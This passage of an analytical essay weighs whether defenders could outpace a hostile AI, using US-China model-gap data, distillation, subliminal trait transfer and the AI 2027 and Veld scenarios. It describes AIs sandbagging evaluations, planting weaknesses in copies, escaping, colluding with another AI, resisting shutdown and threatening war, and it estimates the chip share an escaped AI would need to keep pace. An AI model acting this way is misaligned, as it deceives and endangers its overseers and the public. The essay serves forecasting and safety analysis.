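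A shorter delay would still limit how far ahead such an AI could get. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators such as METR access to companies' internal models before release. But if a hostile AI deliberately did badly on the evaluators' tests and they didn't notice, the defender would learn of its progress no sooner.

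## Copying from the leader, and the measured gap between American and Chinese models

Gan had to guess the diffusion rate δ, which is how fast a follower copies the leader, because nobody has measured it. The closest real case is the competition between American and Chinese AI companies, the only one in which a follower is trying to keep up with a leader whose AI helps build its successor. Chinese companies are some months behind, and both sides want AI to do more of their research. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum in March that she expected self-improving models to dominate AI development in the coming year. However, neither side is a hostile AI, and Chinese companies have far fewer chips than American ones, while a defending AI might have more than its attacker.

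### What copying transfers

A follower can copy in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The idea, and evidence that it works | The code, the data and the lessons of failed attempts |
| Distillation through paid access | The leader's behavior on the tasks the follower asked about | The methods that produced this behavior, and any ability the tasks did not cover |
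| Hiring | Unwritten know-how, such as how to rescue a failing training run | Whatever the leader discovers after the person leaves |
| Stolen model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The whole model at its present level | The data and methods for building its successor |

None of these routes supplies chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States. The American sources also include smuggled chips, purchased training environments (simulated tasks on which an AI practices) and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work. They focus mostly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it.

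To distill a model, a company sends it a large number of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce them. A paying customer usually sees only the text of each answer, but a company that holds the original model's weights can also train its own model to match the probability the original gives to every possible next word, which carries much more information per answer.

The most useful text for copying a stronger model shows how that model works through a task. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") (Qi, 2026) gives the example of a large programming task, where the final code may be less useful than the record of how a strong model read the program, located the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when they failed.

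According to Qi, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that teams linked to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so volume alone would not identify such an account. Anthropic disclosed a larger operation in September. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the Chinese companies have not confirmed the details.

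If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the February collection would contain 16 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. That is too little to replace pre-training, but distillation on this scale can save a company much of the work of producing good examples for the later stages of training. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut around building one's own data pipeline.

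The student model learns only from the teacher's answers. Even a perfect student would only be as good as the teacher was when it gave those answers, and the leader may have a better model by the time the student is trained. To get ahead, the follower needs its own research, as in Gan's model. It also needs enough chips to train on the answers it has collected.

### Building on the leader's latest model

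Recursive self-improvement might not protect a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to build GPT-7, and uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build its own GPT-9. The follower would pay for only that last step, after OpenAI had paid for all the earlier ones, and might even finish GPT-9 before OpenAI does.

This assumes the follower can use the leader's best model for research. A leader could keep that model for itself and sell only weaker models, models with narrow skills, or products its AI has made. If generations became short, even a few months' delay before each release would put the follower several generations behind. The leader could also limit how much each customer uses, which would hurt a follower badly if useful research takes many copies running for months. And it could hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of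 training on its models' outputs, already withholds the full reasoning its models write before they answer. None of these measures would help if the follower stole the weights.

A follower that rents an AI researcher must also supply the chips for its experiments. If experiments account for two thirds of research input, as in the estimate based on OpenAI's spending, ten times as many AI researchers would only about double the follower's speed. A follower with few chips therefore can't take full advantage of the leader's model, even if the leader sells access without restriction.

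### The lag from 2023 to the summer of 2026

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to compare the best Chinese model with the best American one on each day from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. By December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

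The size of the gap depends heavily on how the months are counted. Epoch AI counts from the last day the leader was no better than the follower is now, and treats scores within one point as equal. Other comparisons count from the first day the leader was at least as good. The leader's best score stays flat between releases, so the two dates can be far apart. In Epoch AI's data for 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 when it came out on April 7. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and the best American score stayed within a point of that until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. GLM-5.1 was therefore less than five months behind by Epoch AI's method and eight months behind by the other.

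Almost all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so many studies compare open-weight models with proprietary ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 open-weight models lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months, with a capability gap of eight index points. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion from index points to software efficiency, the leader was about 3.4 times as efficient as the follower. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of seven points.

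Other measurements seemed to show the American lead disappearing. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford University's AI Index findings from the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. In May 2023, the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

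The percentage means little, because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the models. The difference in points is more informative. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, and a 300-point lead means about 85 percent. The lead did shrink on this measure. But voters can only reward differences they notice, and two models that both answer everyday questions well may differ greatly at AI research.

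Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, another record low.

A gap in test scores can close simply because the test has become too easy. SemiAnalysis combined four older benchmarks and rescaled them so that the best result on each was 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 40. By December 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored 95.5 and 94.1. DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, but the tests left little room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI had already begun releasing its o1 reasoning models, which started a new round of competition.

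### One model and two test sets

In late October 2026, the apparent gap between American and Chinese models quadrupled within days, although the models stayed the same. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released its weights on November 4. At launch, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher and that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the top. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index.

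| Model | Score on the old index | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

In the new version of the index, Kimi went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, and from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 behind it. The new version added tests of programming in real software projects and of scientific research, and 60 percent of it is now based on questions or answers that are not public. Kimi did worst, relative to the leaders, on very hard exam questions (37 percent compared with 68) and on the new research tasks (34 compared with 63). It still had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work that was in both versions.

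Part of the change in the measured gap comes from which questions are counted. Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics questions and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the remaining 40, and Kimi scored 45 percent. If both could solve all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full set would be 15 points instead of 27. Both gaps are correct, but the 27-point gap covers only problems that are still hard for the best models.

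Secret questions may also expose a real weakness. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and distillation may help most on the kinds of tasks everyone already knows to ask about. Qi considers the new index fairer than the old one because it gives more weight to long, difficult work. The index's research tasks are the most relevant to the race between an attacker and a defender, since they are closest to what an AI does when it builds a successor.

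By early December, Kimi was in twelfth place with 47 points, while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 in about six weeks. The new test set accounts for 9 of the 15 extra points. The other 6 came from newer American models, which no Chinese company had yet responded to.

Artificial Analysis also introduced a Progress Index that puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka (2026) used it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate how long before each open-weight release a proprietary model had first reached the same score.

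| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (American) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American) | 175 days |

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. The lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. A single measurement therefore depends on when in the cycle it is taken. Jamie Dborin of Doubleword used the same kind of lag to forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka's figure for the lag on that date was three months.

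All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If an American company uses a model internally for two months before selling it and a Chinese company releases its model at once, the true lag is two months longer than the public one. According to Anthropic's paper, some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models proprietary, which makes open-weight models a worse guide to what China can do.

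The gap also depends on computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the new index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. Kimi scores 46. An attacker with the better model but few chips might have to run it at low effort, and a weaker model running on plenty of chips could then beat it.

The American lead over China is also much larger without Kimi. On the day the new index came out, the best models whose weights were already available, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32, 26 points behind the leader. A defender that can't use the one strong model on its side may be much further behind than the headline gap.

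### The difference in chips

The Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. China has plenty of electricity, but its chipmakers can't produce enough advanced chips.

Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's chip output, measured in computing power, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies can also buy or smuggle foreign chips, or rent them in Southeast Asian data centers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the total American advantage at about nine to one. The gap in private AI investment is wider, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, according to the Stanford figures that Rogelberg reports.

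Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States can't. If four American companies of equal size held all the American chips and China combined its own, each company's advantage would be 2.25 instead of 9. Defenders that have most of the world's chips but don't work together would see their advantage shrink in the same way.

If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power (λ = 0.5), a follower with a ninth of the leader's chips does research a third as fast at the same level of software. It would fall further behind every month if it relied only on its own research. Yet there was no lasting increase in the Chinese lag between 2023 and 2025. This may be partly because Chinese companies waste less computing power, and because the leader had fewer chips when it was at the follower's current level. But it is hard to explain the whole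 difference without a large contribution from copying.

### Why the lead seemed to shrink and then grow

The way the gap was measured explains most of the reversal in October, and release dates explain much of the rest. On Raschka's common scale, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas a growing American lead would have increased it. Two releases from one company don't establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that China had nearly caught up by early October and then fell far behind by December.

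The shortage of chips can't explain a reversal by itself, because it also existed while the gap was shrinking. But it could matter more from now on. Qi points out that AI agents learn by attempting tasks repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes a lot of computing power after pre-training. A Chinese company that has found a way to pre-train with less computing power still needs chips for this later training. Anthropic adds that better algorithms are no substitute for chips, because finding those algorithms takes experiments, which need chips too.

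Anthropic also credits distillation for keeping Chinese models close to American ones, and argues that cutting off both distillation and illicit chips could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distilling Claude improved their models. A drop in distillation probably doesn't explain the gap measured in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks after Anthropic's September disclosure, so it had probably collected most of its training data before any new restrictions took effect. Chinese models released in 2027 will be a much better test. If distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, their lag should grow even on a fixed set of private tests.

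Secrecy has had mixed success at preventing copying so far. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from their release in September 2024, but DeepSeek still released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. This fits Davidson's view that the o1 announcement alone made reasoning models easier to build. Advances that depend on something other than an idea may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with proprietary models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a follower with fewer customers can't collect.

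Of the explanations, AI-assisted research matters most for a hostile AI and is the hardest to confirm. Qi argues that American companies are doing more to stop others from learning from their models while using the same models more heavily to build successors. Copying would then help followers less while the leader's feedback loop grew stronger. If Anthropic's pace of progress has nearly doubled with the help of AI, as METR estimated, a company without such help should be losing ground.

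Qi concedes that the evidence does not yet show this happening. If the leader sped up while the follower stayed the same number of months behind, each month of lag would correspond to more index points. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap moved the other way, from seven points and three months to eight points and four months, although rounding could hide a modest acceleration. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI did not regard OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures as strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. Chinese researchers can also rent American models to speed up their own work, so AI-assisted research benefits the follower too as long as the leader sells access.

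These measurements can't show what would happen to the gap if the leader slowed down, which tilmanr and Schaeffer consider the most important question. Two followers could have the same lag today, but one that depends on the leader for most of its progress would slow down too, while one that depends on the leader for little would soon catch up.

### What a defender could copy from a hostile AI

A defender could not count on the published papers, paid access and job changes that help Chinese companies, because a hostile AI in hiding offers none of them. Even if its developer still sold access to it, the AI could keep its best discoveries out of its answers. If the AI had escaped and improved itself elsewhere, the developer would have only the weights of an older version.

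Copying can also make the defender's AI less trustworthy. Stolen weights contain the attacker's abilities and whatever aims it has. With distillation, the defender can read every answer and throw out anything suspicious before training on it, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows experimentally that this precaution can fail.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward, although the lists never mentioned owls.

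A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher on code with security flaws, which was already known to make some models express hostile views on unrelated subjects. They again collected number lists, and this time also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers. Harmful traits also passed through written solutions to math problems, even after a filter removed wrong or objectionable solutions.

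The effect has an important limit, because it largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A mathematical result in the paper helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One small training step toward those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η (eta) is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

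Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any inputs at all, including lists of numbers, therefore pulls the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it is, but never pushes it away. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J and the guarantee is gone.

A Chinese company that distills Claude into its own model should therefore be fairly safe from this effect. A defender would be at greater risk if it started from an earlier version of the attacker, which might be the most capable model it had. Using an unrelated model would prevent the hidden transfer, but answers that openly express an attitude can influence any student model. An attacker that knew it was being copied might also write its answers to plant a weakness in the copy. Cloud and colleagues did not test this.

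The experiments used simple traits and artificial tasks, so they don't show that a student would inherit a complicated plan to take power. Even the harmful students behaved normally about nine times out of ten, but a copy that is only occasionally hostile could pass most of a defender's tests and still do harm in a critical situation.

Copying the attacker's methods carries less of this risk than copying its outputs. If the defender learns how the attacker trains its models, it can try the method on a model and data that it trusts, and check the result. But it would have to run those experiments on its own chips, and would be slower than a follower that trains on the leader's answers.

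## Two scenarios with a misaligned AI

In the models so far, the two sides differ only in their head start, their chips, their software and how much they copy. A hostile AI and the people trying to stop it would differ in other ways. For example, the defenders have to check that their own AI is safe, while the hostile AI may have no legal way to buy chips. Nobody has seen such a contest, but forecasters have written scenarios that put numbers on one. The numbers let readers see which assumptions produce the outcome, though a scenario is not evidence that events will go that way.

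*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The misaligned AI, Agent-4, emerges inside OpenBrain, which is in the lead.

### What a two-month lead is worth

OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help build the next. AI 2027 expresses this help as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier already accounts for time spent waiting for experiments. About half of AI progress normally comes from adding chips, which AI does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times as fast.

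The multiplier on OpenBrain's research speed is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, when China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the model that had just tripled OpenBrain's research speed. Spies also pass on some of OpenBrain's algorithms.

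By August, DeepCent has improved the stolen model and is only two months behind. But it does research at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20. Its research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. Russia also steals algorithms but has no major AI project that could use them.

The next table converts DeepCent's lag into the time OpenBrain would have needed for the same progress without AI, assuming the multiplier grows at a constant percentage rate between the dates in the scenario. The multiplier of 250 for November comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supplies most of the scenario's reasoning about speed.

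| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier during that time | Same progress without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | up to 1.5 | up to 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 33 months |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 16 to 50 | 56 months |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain keeps racing | 3 months | 25 to 250 | 20 years |

DeepCent's lag falls by two thirds between mid-2026 and August 2027, but the progress it has to make up more than triples because the multipliers rise. If they had stopped rising at 4, a two-month lag would amount to eight months of ordinary progress, slightly less than DeepCent's six-month lag did in 2026.

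Twenty years of ordinary progress may add little capability if each further improvement is hard. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better. By that estimate, DeepCent would be behind by the whole step in November. But their 80 percent range runs from 2.3 to 380 years. If the step takes 380 years, a lead worth 20 years of progress would cover only about a twentieth of it.

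The multipliers are also uncertain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that they relied heavily on intuitive judgment. They estimate that an AI that writes code about 100 times as fast would make research as a whole only about 5 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Much higher multipliers require the AI to get far more out of each experiment. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, describes what could produce a 2,500-fold speed-up. It combines four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: the AI would choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and run them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

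### Giving up the best system

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The scenario then splits into two endings.

In one scenario, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. DeepCent's AI detects this, but it is also misaligned and makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI instead of helping people. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone. A close runner-up doesn't help the defenders in this ending because it sides with the attacker.

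In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off. It then builds Safer-1, starting from the early training of the older Agent-2. Safer-1 reasons in English, so people can read its thoughts and would notice if it plotted against them. But it speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 was speeding it up 70-fold by then.

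By December, the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, so OpenBrain has lost its whole lead by switching. But in November, the American government had shut down the AI projects of five other companies and sold most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. In January 2028, OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In February, OpenBrain's next model has a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's best.

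*AI 2027* credits this recovery to the extra chips, but they would not have been enough to make up for the loss of Agent-4. With 2.5 times as many chips as before, Safer-1 does only as much as an AI with a multiplier of 50 would have done on the old ones, even if research speeds up in proportion to the chips. OpenBrain also needed to quickly get a better model that it could trust.

As a rough calculation, suppose OpenBrain had still lacked a usable AI researcher when DeepCent drew level, and DeepCent's multiplier was 50. If software efficiency triples with each year's worth of ordinary progress, DeepCent's software would be 25 times as good as OpenBrain's after three weeks. With r = 2, that is the largest software gap that a fivefold advantage in chips can close. With its original twofold advantage, OpenBrain could close only a fourfold gap, which DeepCent would open in nine days. Software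 would probably improve more slowly per year of ordinary progress by that stage, so OpenBrain might have longer. But at multipliers this high, even a large advantage in chips makes up for only a short delay in getting a usable AI researcher.

Two other assumptions help OpenBrain. Its cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow DeepCent down by 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February. If research speed is proportional to computing power, a 40 percent slowdown has the same effect as raising OpenBrain's chip advantage from 5-fold to more than 8-fold. OpenBrain also finds a training method that makes Safer-2 aligned within about two months. AI 2027 presents this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from that starting point, and acknowledges that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

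The defenders are ahead again but can't impose their terms. In July 2028, OpenBrain's aligned AI makes a deal with DeepCent's misaligned AI, giving it a minority of the resources in space.

### How the authors' forecasts changed

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025, they moved their dates later still. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because it assumed that partial automation would speed up research less.

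The forecasts got shorter again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change came on November 10, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this happening by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also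 think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the AI itself.

At a speed-up of 1.7, a two-month lead amounts to only 3.4 months of ordinary progress. The years-long leads in the scenario require a much greater acceleration than METR has estimated so far. The estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's speed-up from all causes were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

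### An escaped AI with few chips

Kokotajlo later admitted that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is flawed because Agent-4 does not resist being shut down. Steven Veld's 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project explores what might happen if Agent-4 escaped instead.

In this version, OpenBrain's two close American rivals merge into Elaris Labs, which has an aligned AI. A copy of Agent-4 reaches DeepCent, where it secretly cooperates with DeepCent's misaligned AI and passes on its knowledge of algorithms. By early November, about a month later, China leads the United States in AI for the first time. Both countries then shut Agent-4 off, but copies survive on scattered computers elsewhere.

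The escaped copies have far too little computing power to compete with Elaris. Agent-4 therefore offers its services to governments that have no advanced AI of their own, and more than a dozen accept. The United States gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's chips. It also offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4.

By late November, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, DeepCent's AI, estimate that they have a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. They expect this chance to fall as Elaris improves its AI, and in December the United States narrowly regains the lead. The two misaligned AIs then threaten a devastating war to get a deal. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the aligned AI gets a quarter for people. Kokotajlo finds these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar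 things often happen in the AI Futures Project's war games.

DeepCent's AI has a whole country's computing power, so the scenario only partly tests an attacker with few chips. How much computing power an AI could obtain on its own is very uncertain, but we can calculate how much better its software would have to be to keep pace. The next table does this by inverting the earlier condition for closing a software gap.

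| Attacker's chips compared with the defender's | Software advantage needed if r = 1.2 | If r = 2 | If r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 times | 25 times | 11 times |
| 5% | 64 million times | 400 times | 90 times |
| 1% | 1 trillion times | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

Figures in *AI 2027* imply that the world has the equivalent of about 83 million top-end 2024 chips in August 2027. An escaped AI with 10,000 of them would have about 0.02 percent as many as OpenBrain has after the government pools the chips. No plausible software advantage would let it keep pace with OpenBrain in research.

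An attacker that gets several percent of the defender's chips is more dangerous, and how dangerous again depends on the assumed speed of progress. At the multipliers in *AI 2027*, a two-month lead in September 2027 equals 56 months of ordinary progress. If software efficiency triples with every 12 months of ordinary progress, the attacker's software is about 170 times as good as the defender's. With r = 2, the attacker could keep pace with only 8 percent of the defender's chips. If efficiency only doubles in that time, it would need 20 percent. If progress is only 1.7 times as fast as normal, a two-month lead makes the attacker's software less than 1.4 times as good, and it would need at least 86 percent of the defender's chips. An escaped AI could therefore stay ahead for long only if research was already extremely fast when it left.

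Even then, scattered chips may be of little use for training a successor. In Veld's scenario, the treaty that ends the conflict prevents AI training by cutting the fast connections between chips. An escaped AI that rents small amounts of computing power in many places would also lack them. It could still run many copies of itself and carry out attacks, but it would have trouble improving itself.

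This may be one reason a misaligned AI would prefer to stay where it is. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but not the most likely path, since an AI that seems trustworthy keeps its access to the company's computing power and may get to design its successor. A defender should therefore not assume the attacker has few chips, because an attacker inside the leading company could have more than anyone else.

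### What it costs to be the defender

Safety work most obviously slows a developer down by using computing power for alignment research and monitoring. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 3 percent of its computing power for alignment. In Veld's scenario, one of its rivals raises the share it uses for safety from 4 to 9 percent after its AI causes four deaths, and Elaris later uses 20 percent. If research speed is proportional to computing power, using 20 percent for safety makes other research 20 percent slower.

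Giving up a capable AI slows research far more. When OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, its multiplier falls by 71 percent. To make up for this with chips alone, it would need 3.5 times as many if research speed is proportional to computing power, and about 12 times as many if speed rises only with the square root of computing power. Elaris slows down in a similar way when it keeps its AI's reasoning readable, and it falls further behind OpenBrain even though it has more chips. Later, a rival's research on interpreting AI models lets Elaris adopt the more efficient, unreadable kind of reasoning without the bad behavior it had seen before. Safety research can thus make a defender faster in the long run.

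The attacker has the same kind of problem, because it has to make sure its successor shares its goals. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, Agent-4 begins with no better understanding of how to do this than people have. But it can put 300,000 copies of itself to work, each thinking 60 times as fast as a person, while OpenBrain has about ten human specialists and many copies of a weaker AI. A less careful or less capable attacker could lose control of its successor, but that might not help the defenders, since the successor might be just as hostile to people.

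Defenders also lose time while they decide what to do. In Veld's scenario, researchers report their concerns about Agent-4 at the end of September, and the government orders it shut down in late October, after a week of tests with ambiguous results. At a multiplier of 50 to 70, that month is equivalent to four to six years of ordinary research. The delay is hard to avoid because shutting down the country's best AI on weak evidence could needlessly give China the lead.

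The defenders may not know that they have an opponent. The United States notices that DeepCent's AI has suddenly become much better, but does not discover that DeepCent has a copy of Agent-4. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the attacker gains the most when it moves fast and the defender reacts late.

Law and government can slow defenders down, but also give them their largest advantage. No company could have taken its competitors' chips in November 2027 without the government. An attacker without legal standing has to deceive people, steal or find allies to get chips, money and power plants, and each of these risks discovery. But the advantage belongs to whoever controls the institutions. If officials trust a misaligned AI, as they do when OpenBrain keeps racing, they will give it the chips.

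### Whether good AIs can offset bad ones

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) His reasons are that attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. It may also be necessary to prevent bad AIs from existing, which takes much more power than guarding against them.

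If attack is much easier than defense, a defender can have better software and more chips and still lose. Suppose an attacker needs one dangerous pathogen, while the defender has to protect billions of people from every possible one. Doubling the defender's research speed may not make up for this. Defenders are also slowed down if they aren't sure their own AI is safe, because they will check its plans before letting it act, and checking takes longer as the plans get more complicated. If they skip the checks, they might hand power to a second hostile AI.

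Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He concludes that the only feasible solutions may be extreme ones, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AIs, building massive defenses, or relying on friendly AIs that people can no longer correct or shut down. The last option would remove the delays caused by human oversight, but people would have only one chance to get the AI's goals right.

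The strongest reply is that a hostile AI may have to act before it is ready. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on conflicts among many AIs, points out that an AI that expects to be shut down or replaced may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overestimate its strength or misunderstand its situation. The defenders would then face a series of weak attackers before a strong one, and each failed attempt would give them evidence and a reason to prepare. Companies currently replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model would have little time to wait.

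This reply weakens Byrnes's argument most where chips matter. Agent-4 gets weaker relative to Elaris with every week it waits, so it settles for a deal when its chance of victory is 10 percent. If the defenders have most of the world's computing power and know about the attacker, delay helps them, even if their AI is slower to act and spends a fifth of its chips on safety.

The reply is weaker if a small attacker can do enormous damage. Agent-4 and its ally would probably lose a war, but they still get three quarters of space because the defenders care about the people who would die in it. An AI that acts early may fail to take over and still cause a catastrophe. Also, not every misaligned AI faces replacement. One that helps design its successor can pass on its goals, so it has less reason to hurry.

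Veld points out that having more AI companies makes at least one aligned AI more likely, but also at least one misaligned AI. An early attack or other warning sign helps only if the people in charge respond to it. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the committee sees the same evidence, and a change in two votes decides whether OpenBrain gives up Agent-4.
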